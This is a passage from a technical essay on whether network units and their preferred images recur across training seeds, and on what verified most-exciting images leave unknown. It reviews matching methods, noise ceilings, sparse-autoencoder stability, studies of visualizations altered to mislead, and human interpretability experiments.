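$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Corr}\left(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the units' responses to the same images, $N$ is the number of units in each layer, and $\pi$ is the pairing.

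One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. A looser method, semi-matching, pairs each unit in one layer with whichever unit in the other correlates with it best, even if several units share a partner. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show how this can mislead. If a six-unit layer contains copies of every unit from two three-unit layers, each small layer matches the large one perfectly, even if the small layers have nothing in common.

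Their alternative, soft matching, lets a unit divide its match among several partners but requires every unit in both layers to take an equal share overall. In the same example, each small layer matches only half the units in the large one, so the score is 0.5.

Linear mapping predicts each unit in B from a weighted sum of all the units in A, rather than matching it with a partner. The weights are fitted on some images and tested on others.

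These methods can give different ceilings for the same two networks. Suppose A has two units that respond to independent features $p$ and $q$ of equal variance, while the units in B respond to $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(q-p)/\sqrt{2}$. Both layers contain the same information, but one-to-one matching gives an average correlation of 0.71, while linear mapping gives 1.

Matching can also pair units by chance. With only 100 test images, the best match among 4,096 unrelated units will typically correlate at about 0.35 with the target. Choosing the match on one set of images and measuring its correlation on another avoids this.

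### Early comparisons between seeds

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, classifying between 58.65% and 58.84% of the ImageNet validation images correctly.

When Li and colleagues compared units between networks using semi-matching, the best-matched units in the first layer had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. They concluded that training reliably produces some features but produces others only in some networks.

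They also suggested why one-to-one matching often did much worse than semi-matching for the same unit. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching gives the sixth unit an almost unrelated partner. A poor one-to-one match therefore doesn't prove that the other network lacks the feature.

Later studies disagreed about how much the networks share. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared groups of units under a strict matching rule and found almost no similarity between deep networks with different seeds. Mehrer and colleagues found that changing only the seed could alter a network's internal representations about as much as training it on images with different statistics. The networks differed mostly in how they arranged individual images within a category, while the category averages were more consistent.

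Khosla and Williams asked whether individual units recur across networks, or whether networks share only the space that the units span. They mixed the units of one network by gradually rotating its activations, which changes each unit's tuning but preserves the geometry of the whole layer. The soft-matching score, which should not change if individual units are arbitrary, fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the two networks had different architectures or different training images. Individual units therefore recur more than chance would predict, though the matches are far from exact.

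### AlexNets as a population of animals

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of these mappings, treating networks as individual animals in a population. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, they wanted to compare a model with a brain using the same kind of mapping that relates one brain to another. They looked for the strictest set of functions that still maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. To learn how to identify this set, they started with a population of networks, in which they could record every unit.

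The population consisted of AlexNets trained without labels on 64 by 64 pixel images, a design that earlier work had used to model mouse visual cortex. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Thobani and colleagues replaced each rectifier with a smooth version, softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, and added noise after it to imitate spike counts. A Poisson distribution would have prevented the usual gradient-based training, so they drew from a gamma distribution that, like the Poisson, has no negative values and has a variance equal to its mean.

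The noise was weak because they multiplied the softplus output by 100 before drawing from the distribution. A unit with an output of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a single pass and 0.014 after averaging over their 50 passes. As with dropout, the designers chose the amount of noise. Its direct effect on a unit's averaged response is too small to explain a poor match between networks.

They recorded the responses of the units at the center of each layer's field of view to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They fitted each mapping on the responses to 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest. A layer's score was the median share of variance explained across its units, averaged over both mapping directions and all pairs of networks.

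Linear mapping did only moderately well in the intermediate layers. But when Thobani and colleagues compared the same layers just before the activation function, the networks were close to linearly related. The activation function weakened this linear relation, and the weighted sums at the start of the next layer restored it. The researchers call this repeated loss and recovery "zippering".

The two-unit example shows how an activation function can make two networks differ. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and both networks apply a rectifier. The table shows the outputs of both units in A, the output of B's first unit, and the best linear prediction of that output from A's outputs.

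| $p$, $q$ | Outputs in A | Output in B | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.35 |

A linear map predicts B's unit perfectly before the rectifier but explains only two thirds of the variance after it. This is because B's unit responds only when both features are positive, and no weighted sum of A's outputs can reproduce that.

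The correction, which Thobani and colleagues call the Zippering Transform, works as follows.

1. Undo the activation function in the source network. For a softplus output $y$, the original input is $\ln(e^y-1)$.
2. Apply a fitted linear map to these inputs.
3. Apply softplus to the result, which gives the prediction for the target network.

If the example uses softplus, inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 1.31 and 0.31. Step 1 recovers 1 and −1, step 2 combines them into 0, and step 3 gives 0.69, which is exactly the output of B's unit. This wouldn't work with an ordinary rectifier, because it turns every negative input into zero, so step 1 could not recover the original value.

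The transform predicted responses substantially better than linear mapping. An approximate version, for cases where the activation function is unknown, also outperformed linear mapping, but by a smaller margin. Soft matching had the lowest accuracy of the methods. Its similarity score was even lower for layers 2 and 3 than for layers 2 and 4.

An accurate mapping could still be too flexible if it made all layers look alike. Thobani and colleagues therefore measured how much better each method mapped a layer to the same layer in another network than to different layers. The Zippering Transform did better than linear mapping and soft matching on this measure too.

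Thobani and colleagues then tried the methods on recordings from 31 mice shown 118 visual stimuli. The ranking was similar, with soft matching last and the approximate Zippering Transform ahead of linear mapping. In human fMRI recordings, the transform was no better than linear mapping, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons to show the effect of an activation function. They acknowledge that the differences between networks trained from different seeds may not resemble the differences between animals' brains.

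When they predicted ordinary network units from fMRI responses, they set the units' noise ceiling to 1 because those networks were deterministic. They therefore did not treat the imperfect match between seeds as a noise ceiling for individual units.

### The question that retraining answers

A cross-seed ceiling estimates how much of a unit's tuning comes from the training recipe (the architecture, data and training method) and how much from the seed. Suppose the experimenter has found the right counterpart in every network. The response in network $k$ is then

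$$r_k(x) = s(x) + d_k(x)$$

where $s$ is the part that all the networks share and $d_k$ is specific to one seed. This resembles a noise model, but $d_k$ is not noise. It is a fixed function of the image, and the same network repeats it exactly. Maier and colleagues' analysis of trials that differ in signal therefore fits better than the ordinary formula.

If the seed-specific parts are unrelated, two counterparts correlate at $S/(S+D)$, where $S$ is the variance of the shared part and $D$ is the variance of each seed-specific part. A predictor that captured the shared part perfectly, but nothing specific to the seed, could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{S/(S+D)}$ with one network's unit. For counterparts that correlate at 0.64, this limit is 0.8.

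A predictor fitted to the unit's own responses can exceed this limit and reach 1, because its training data contain $d_k$ as well as $s$.

### How much recurs

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared dozens of vision networks. Networks trained from different random seeds matched most closely in the early layers, and the match declined with depth. Matching units one to one scored lower than linear mapping but well above chance. Rotating one network's activations to fit the other's did nearly as well as linear mapping, so the activations have much the same geometry in both networks even where individual units differ.

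They also found that early layers matched almost as well on altered ImageNet pictures as on ordinary ones, while later layers diverged more as the images became less like the training data. MEIs are also unlike ordinary photographs, so a cross-seed ceiling measured on photographs may overstate how well deep units match on MEIs.

Some of the mismatch between units may arise because each unit responds to a mixture of features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, start from the hypothesis that this mixing happens because networks represent more features than they have units. If a unit in A responds to one feature and its best partner in B responds equally to three, they correlate at only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, even though both networks represent that feature. Small artificial networks with 64 known features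 mixed those features differently when trained from different seeds, and almost every unit's correlation with its best match was below 0.5.

Longon and colleagues then separated the mixtures with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They compared two seeds each of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Features matched better than units did in both of the transformer's layers and in the later ResNet50 layer, but worse in ResNet50's intermediate layer. Longon and colleagues caution that the autoencoders may have created some of the similarity instead of uncovering it.

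Autoencoder features also depend on the autoencoder's own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. The language model was the same each time, so the other 70% reflect differences in the analysis, not in the network.

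Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features recurred nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between.

These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. Gerasimov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions that two features represent. At that minimum, one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this kind of count and a stricter one that also requires the weights that detect the feature to match. The two studies also used different language models and numbers of features, so 30% and 75% are not estimates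 of the same quantity.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely recurred were individually unimportant. Removing them damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features did. But together, the unstable features spanned much the same space in every autoencoder. Those trained from different seeds seem to divide this space along different directions, as networks A and B did with $p$ and $q$.

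### The best available predictor

To test whether a more complicated mapping could beat the Zippering Transform, Thobani and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to predict one AlexNet's responses from another's, using a million response patterns instead of 8,000. The network did not do substantially better, which they took as some evidence that the transform was already close to the highest possible accuracy.

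This is a sensible way to judge a mapping, but the score is a lower bound on predictability, apart from chance errors in the test. A larger network, more data or a better training method might achieve a higher score.

The seven-layer network receives only the other AlexNet's activations, so the limit it estimates may really be below 1. If one AlexNet gives identical activations for a picture and its mirror image, nothing computed from those activations can exactly predict a unit in the other that responds differently to the two pictures. For predictors that receive the image itself, the limit is 1, because the target network computes the unit's exact response from the pixels.

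An experimenter can still fit a strong image-based predictor and use it as a benchmark. Suppose the ordinary predictor, trained on 5,000 images, has a correlation of 0.60 with a unit, and a larger one trained on a million images reaches 0.80. The experimenter then knows that the ordinary predictor misses something learnable. But dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives a normalized correlation of 0.75, which is too high, because the true ceiling is 1 and the normalized correlation should be 0.60. If someone later built a predictor that reached 0.90, the ratio would fall to 0.67, although neither the unit nor the ordinary predictor had changed.

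If both predictors learned only from photographs, the stronger one may share the weaker one's mistakes about synthesized images. Even giving the predictor the target's architecture doesn't guarantee success. Han and colleagues found that the correct architecture sometimes did worse than a wrong one.

### A unit that only one network has

Suppose an experimenter trains five networks and examines three units in the first. The correlations in the table are invented. The last column gives each unit's correlation with its best match in each of the other four networks, averaged over the four.

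| Unit | Ordinary predictor | Stronger predictor | Match in other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Clock detector | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Face detector | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A rule requiring a match of at least 0.7 would reject the clock detector. Yet the unit responds identically every time, the ordinary predictor captures 81% of its variance, and its MEI could be excellent. If setting the unit's output to zero stopped the network from recognizing clocks, the unit would clearly matter to that network.

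Taking the square root of the match, 0.30, gives a cross-seed ceiling of 0.55, and dividing the predictor's score of 0.90 by this ceiling gives a normalized correlation of 1.64. The result exceeds 1 because the predictor has learned the seed-specific part of the response, which the ceiling leaves out.

Conversely, the cross-seed rule accepts the face detector because it recurs in every network, even though the ordinary predictor captures only a quarter of its variance and could easily produce a poor MEI. Comparing the two predictors exposes the poor fit, since the ordinary predictor's correlation of 0.50 is only 59% of the stronger predictor's 0.85. The ratio is 95% for the clock detector and 97% for the edge detector. The benchmark is therefore more useful than the cross-seed ceiling for choosing which fitted predictors to trust, although showing the MEI to the real unit is a better test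 than either.

Before concluding that only one network detects clocks, the experimenter should also try to predict the clock detector with a linear mapping from another network's units. If the mapping predicts it well, the other network has the same information spread over several units.

### Recurrence as evidence about a recipe

The claim that image classifiers develop clock detectors is about the training recipe, and four of the five networks are evidence against it. For a claim of this kind, only units that recur across the retrained networks should count, just as a neuroscientist wouldn't describe macaque V4 on the basis of a cell type found in only one monkey.

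There is also a theoretical argument that recurring units are the ones the task requires. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call a unit "used" if its nonlinearity has a real effect on the next layer during the task. They prove that if two networks are linearly related before the activation function at two successive layers, each used unit in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale. The rotated units in A and B show why, since the layers were perfectly related before the rectifier but not after it, so the next layers would generally not be linearly related.

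The theorem also gives a minimum fraction of units that must match. If no network of the same design can solve the task with fewer than $m$ used units in a layer of $d$ units, at least $m/d$ of the layer's units have counterparts. For example, if the task requires 60 used units in a layer of 100, at least 60% have counterparts. Another theorem extends the matching backwards from the final layer, but only for networks without redundant units, and with rare exceptions.

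Yamins and Nayebi leave the question of whether real networks meet these conditions to future work, and some evidence counts against the task as the main cause of recurrence. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of the agreement between seeds formed during the first pass through the training data, well before the networks became accurate, and they attribute this agreement mainly to the images and the architecture. Mehrer and colleagues found that networks became less alike internally as their performance improved. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories received 10,000 more updates under the same conditions. Both groups ended with about 98.5% accuracy, but their internal representations still differed.

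Recurrence can therefore support a claim about the training recipe as a whole without showing that the task made the unit necessary. To test the task's role, an experimenter could retrain the same architecture on the same images with a different task and see which units still recur. Removing recurring and non-recurring units separately and comparing the loss in accuracy would test whether the recurring units matter more to the network's performance.

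The number of networks also matters, because a unit that appears in half of all training runs will be missing from all four of the other networks about one time in 16. With 95 comparisons per feature, Gerasimov and colleagues can estimate a recurrence rate with a standard error of at most about 0.05, but training 96 vision networks takes far more compute than training 96 autoencoders.

A claim about preferred images requires more than matching responses to photographs. The experimenter should also show the first network's MEI to the matched units in the other networks and compare each unit's response with the strongest response that a direct search can find for it. If the MEI drives the first unit to 95% of its strongest known response but its counterparts to only 40% of theirs, the image is specific to one trained network rather than shared by networks trained with the same recipe.

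## What a verified preferred image leaves unknown

Suppose the predictor is accurate and its MEI drives the real unit as strongly as any image a direct search can find. The experimenter then knows one image and the response to it, but very different units can share both. The table shows three two-pixel units with the same preferred image and response to it. The numbers are relative to each unit's resting rate, so a negative number means suppression.

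| Unit | Two bright pixels (0.71, 0.71) | One bright pixel (1, 0) | Bright beside dark (0.71, −0.71) | Two dark pixels (−0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.41 |
| $\lvert a+b\rvert$ | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.41 |
| $3.41\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MEI doesn't show what else excites a unit, what suppresses it or how quickly its response falls as the image changes. Two dark pixels suppress the linear unit, excite the absolute-value unit as much as the MEI does, and have no effect on the threshold unit. A single bright pixel is a good stimulus for two of the units but doesn't excite the third.

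### Different images with the same response

The complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described are the classic case of invariance, in which many different images excite a unit equally. The standard model of such a cell uses two striped filters, $g_1$ and $g_2$, whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle:

$$r = \sqrt{(g_1\cdot x)^2 + (g_2\cdot x)^2}$$

If the stripes in the picture slide sideways, one term falls and the other rises by the same amount, so the response stays constant. Sliding them by half a cycle swaps light and dark everywhere, which produces a picture that has a correlation of −1 with the original but evokes the same response. The MEI shows the stripes at one arbitrary position, so it looks just like the MEI of a simple cell.

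Restarting the search would reveal an ideal complex cell, because each restart could end at a different position. But restarts find only the images that produce the strongest responses, so they would not show whether a unit with a single best image also responds almost as well to a wide variety of others.

Ding and colleagues synthesized sets of 20 varied images, called "diverse exciting inputs", for mouse V1 neurons. The predicted response to these images was about 85% of that to the MEI. If a neuron prefers a fixed pattern beside a texture, the texture varies across the set while the pattern stays the same. A single MEI shows only one version of the texture, so every detail of it looks as important as the fixed pattern. The diverse images also evoked strong responses in the animals, so the invariance was real, though weaker than predicted.

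Images that evoke 85% of a unit's maximum response can differ from one another even if the unit is linear. At fixed contrast, each such image has a correlation of 0.85 with the linear unit's preferred image, and the rest of it can be any pattern the unit ignores. Twenty of these images, made as different as possible, would have an average correlation of about 0.71 with one another. For an ideal complex cell, twenty images with the preferred stripes shifted evenly across a full cycle would have an average correlation of −0.05, and all would evoke the maximum response. A set of diverse images is therefore evidence of invariance only if it varies more than a linear unit's set would.

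### What suppresses a unit

Franke and colleagues used their digital twins of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to synthesize a most exciting input (MEI) and a least exciting input for each neuron. They also screened 1.2 million photographs for the ones with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They matched the contrast of all the images within each neuron's receptive field, although equal contrast does not guarantee an equal effect on a nonlinear cell.

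They focused on "non-sparse" neurons, which respond to most images in a graded way. These neurons tend to fire steadily even when the screen is gray, so their activity has room to fall. The photographs that suppressed such a neuron resembled one another more than random photographs did, and about as much as its most activating photographs did. This held for all 168 non-sparse neurons in V4. In V1, the suppressive photographs were significantly coherent for 281 of 315 non-sparse neurons, and the activating photographs were for 293.

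In V1, the suppressive images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width, stripe position and texture. The textbook models don't predict this. When Franke and colleagues simulated a simple cell, its least activating photographs had the preferred orientation with the stripes shifted, and a simulated complex cell had no coherent set of least activating photographs. In real neurons, they found no consistent relationship between preferred and suppressive features, so nobody could infer the suppressive image from the MEI.

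For each neuron, the researchers took the test photograph with the lowest predicted response and checked where its recorded response ranked. For non-sparse neurons, the rank was usually low and the response was below the resting rate. For sparse neurons, which respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, the twins still identified strongly activating photographs, but the photograph with the lowest predicted response could rank almost anywhere.

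Franke and colleagues attribute this failure to the neurons' narrow range of weak responses. If a neuron responds to 5 of 75 test photographs and stays at its resting rate for the other 70, noise alone determines the recorded order of those 70, so even a perfect predictor could not pick the lowest. The signal variance among the 70 is zero, and so is their noise ceiling. The ceiling for all 75 may still be high because of the five strong responses. A sparse neuron can therefore pass the acceptance step without providing any evidence about its weak responses.

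The experimenters did not show the synthesized least exciting inputs to the monkeys. They tested these images only on the independent predictors also used for the MEIs, where they ranked near the bottom of the comparison images. The evidence from real neurons comes from photographs in the test set, which had 75 images for V1 and 150 for V4.

Network units with a rectifier raise a similar problem, because their output can't fall below zero. Suppose a unit's output is $\max(0,\,2p-3q)$, where $p$ and $q$ measure how much of two features an image contains. An image with only the second feature gives zero, just as a blank image does. The suppression shows only when both features are present: $p=1$ gives an output of 2 on its own but 0 together with $q=1$. The MEI would contain the first feature but not the second. An experimenter can find the second feature by minimizing the rectifier's input,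 then confirm that it lowers the unit's output by adding it to the MEI.

### Predicting other responses from the extremes

Knowing a unit's best and worst images may not be enough to predict its other responses. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, formalize this as a set of theorems. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers between 0 and 1. A visualization provides the images with the lowest and highest responses, and the values of those responses, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. A "decoder" is any rule that uses this information to predict the response to a new image.

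One decoder always guesses halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so its error is never more than half the range. The main theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every unit there is another one with exactly the same visualization, and for that unit the decoder's error on some image is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof constructs pairs of simple functions. For example, suppose each image is a single pixel with a value $x$ between 0 and 1. One unit gives 0 until $x=0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1 at $x=1$. Another rises steadily from 0 to 1 by $x=0.5$ and stays there. Both have their lowest response at $x=0$ and their highest at $x=1$, so the visualization can be identical. But at $x=0.5$ one responds with 0 and the other with 1, so any single guess of the response there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

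The same bound holds if the unit is known to belong to a neural network, to belong to a trained one, or to have a response that never falls as any pixel gets brighter. A decoder can't even reliably tell whether a new image's response is closer to the minimum or the maximum. For convex functions, whose graphs never bulge upwards, the guaranteed error falls only to a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how fast the response can change helps if the limit is tight enough. Complete prediction is possible only for constant functions and for functions of a single input whose graph is a straight line.

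These worst-case results show that misleading units exist, but not that training usually produces them. Geirhos and colleagues leave the typical case as an open problem. Franke and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of it for V4. They used a model trained to match human judgments of similarity to measure how similar each of about 200,000 images was to a neuron's most and least activating images. A linear formula using these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. With random images in place of the extremes, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. The extremes therefore carry information, but this formula and similarity measure leave most of the variation unexplained.

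The theorems also apply to strongly activating photographs, because two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on the rest. They don't apply to the fitted predictor, which predicts the unit's response to every image. An accurate predictor contains far more information about the unit than the unit's MEI does, and an experimenter who publishes only the MEI leaves most of that information out.

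### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the networks respond to photographs. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test images.

Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, a unit $D$ that responds to donuts, and a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. Three more units combine them:

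$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any response of $D$ or $F$. Suppose it is 100. For a photograph of a feather with $F=8$ and $D=1$, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ responds with 8. For a synthesized donut with $F=1$ and $D=12$, $B$ is 12 and $C$ is 0, so $A$ responds with 12. Unit $A$ detects feathers in photographs and donuts in the images that activation maximization produces at each step.

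The researchers could make a unit's visualization show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa, by adding a circuit with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images generated during the visualization search. This is an easy task because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, and the classifier was right for 99.49% of held-out images. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of the image-recognition network Inception-V1 changed every unit's visualization but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

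Another method, which needs no classifier, adds a "silent" unit whose strongly negative offset keeps its output at zero for all photographs in the training set. Synthesized images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, enough to overcome the offset, and the silent unit then guides the rest of the search. With this method, Geirhos and colleagues made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

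These images would pass the check on the real unit, because the synthesized donut does activate $A$ strongly. A predictor fitted to photographs would instead learn that $A$ responds to feathers, and its MEI would probably show a feather. The classifier would classify that image as synthetic, so the real unit would respond weakly and the experimenter would notice the mismatch. But if the experimenter then tried to correct the predictor by adding synthesized images to its training data, the predictor might learn the donut response too, and the search could end at a verified picture of a donut. Comparing that picture with the photographs that most activate the unit would reveal the problem.

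Photographs aren't a complete safeguard. Geirhos and colleagues cite Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who changed which photographs activate a unit most without changing its synthesized images, and Bareeva and colleagues (2024), who manipulated visualizations by fine-tuning the network. All of these attacks require access to the weights and intent to deceive. They matter for an outside auditor, but they provide little evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with.

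### Different activity in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a sanity check for unaltered networks. If a synthesized picture of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this in Inception-V1 by synthesizing ten images for each of ten output classes. In each layer, they ranked the units by activation and correlated the ranks between pairs of images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is the typical similarity of two photographs from different classes.

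Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesized images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesized cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of airplanes or pizza do. The similarity rose only in the last third. To test whether any unfamiliar picture would score as low, the researchers used photographs from two other collections, one with no classes from the training set. Same-class photographs from these collections were much more similar to each other, except in the last few layers, so ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the low scores.

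Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images, but the measurement alone doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The correlation counts every unit in a layer equally, including many with little influence on the cat output. A synthesized image and a photograph could activate the few influential units similarly and still differ in the rest. Weighting each unit by its effect on the output would make the test sharper. The experiment also covered only one network, one visualization method and units in the last layer.

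Passing the check wouldn't prove that an image is good either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass, and a unit in it that responds to grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, though the cow is irrelevant to the unit's response.

### What people can predict from the images

A preferred image should help a person predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels from Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. The photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, to make the task as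 easy as possible.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts and newcomers did not differ significantly. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as a reader of a typical paper on MEIs does, they chose correctly about 65% of the time with a synthesized image and 73% with a photograph.

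Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues accept this because the purpose of explaining a network is usually to understand its behavior on natural images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that people can solve such trials by grouping pictures by subject. If the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the test photographs, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the channel detects. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating examples with uninformative pictures, which should reduce accuracy to 50% if the task measures understanding.

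Synthesized images are often said to isolate the cause of a response, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely accompany it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different part of each with a square. Each square was filled with the average color of the pixels it hid. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

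With 50 online participants in each group, accuracy was 67% with synthesized images, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of examples, including photographs, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63%. Synthesized images therefore helped slightly, but didn't isolate causes better than photographs did. The fixed size of the squares may have been too coarse to show a finer understanding.

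Larger and newer networks are no easier to understand in this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped more than synthesized images in every network, with scores of about 80%. None of the newer networks did better than the decade-old Inception-V1.

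They then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same examples but drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthesized images. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not necessarily understandable in the harder one. Participants learned little from the extreme images that applied to less extreme ones, even though the activations formed one smooth distribution with no separate group at the top.

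Better synthesis methods may close some of the gap. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a method that brings the statistics of synthesized images closer to those of real ones. In a study with 58 people, its images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods, both when participants compared them with strongly activating photographs and when they described them in their own words. Neither task required participants to predict a response. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test that did, again using covered squares, with 174 participants and three networks. How likely participants were to choose correctly depended on both the visualization method and the network, so results for one method on Inception-V1 may not apply to other methods or networks.

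### Checks beyond the best image

Describing a unit requires evidence from more of its response range, so it helps to find a set of images for each unit instead of a single MEI. The set should include diverse exciting inputs and, if the unit's activity can fall below its resting level, a least exciting input. Borowski and colleagues point out that a feature that drives a unit to only 70% of its maximum will not appear in a maximally activating image. It would not appear in a set restricted to 85% of the maximum either, so the experimenter should repeat the search at lower levels. Showing a network unit 20 images at each of three levels takes only 60 queries.

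The experimenter can check all of these synthesized images against photographs from the whole response range. This involves sorting a large collection by the unit's response and showing several examples from the top, the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, the middle and the bottom, with the response printed beside each one. If the MEI shows a donut and the top photographs show feathers, the unit needs further study. For a neuron, the fitted predictor can do the sorting, but the experimenter should then record real responses to a sample from each level. For sparse neurons, the noise ceiling within the lower levels may be close to zero, in which case a wrong order within those levels is not evidence against the predictor.

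The experimenter should also test the predictor on images near the MEI, where photographs are scarce and the predictor's errors are most likely to affect the MEI. The experimenter can shift the MEI, rotate it, gray out parts of it or blend it gradually with a strongly activating photograph, then predict the response to each version before measuring it. In a network with a fooling circuit, the response should change abruptly at the point in the blend where the classifier starts to classify the images as photographs. The comparison between predicted and measured responses should include their size, which a correlation doesn't measure.

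Such a test can distinguish some of the three units at the start, but not all of them. Moving the image 40 degrees around the circle of equal contrast, away from the MEI, lowers the response of $a+b$ from 1.41 to 1.08 but that of the threshold unit to 0.28, so these two are easy to tell apart. However, $\lvert a+b\rvert$ gives the same responses as $a+b$ throughout. To distinguish those two, the experimenter has to show them an image far from the MEI, such as two dark pixels.

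For a neuron, these tests need their own noise ceiling, computed from repeated presentations of the altered images, because a ceiling applies only to the kind of images used to estimate it.
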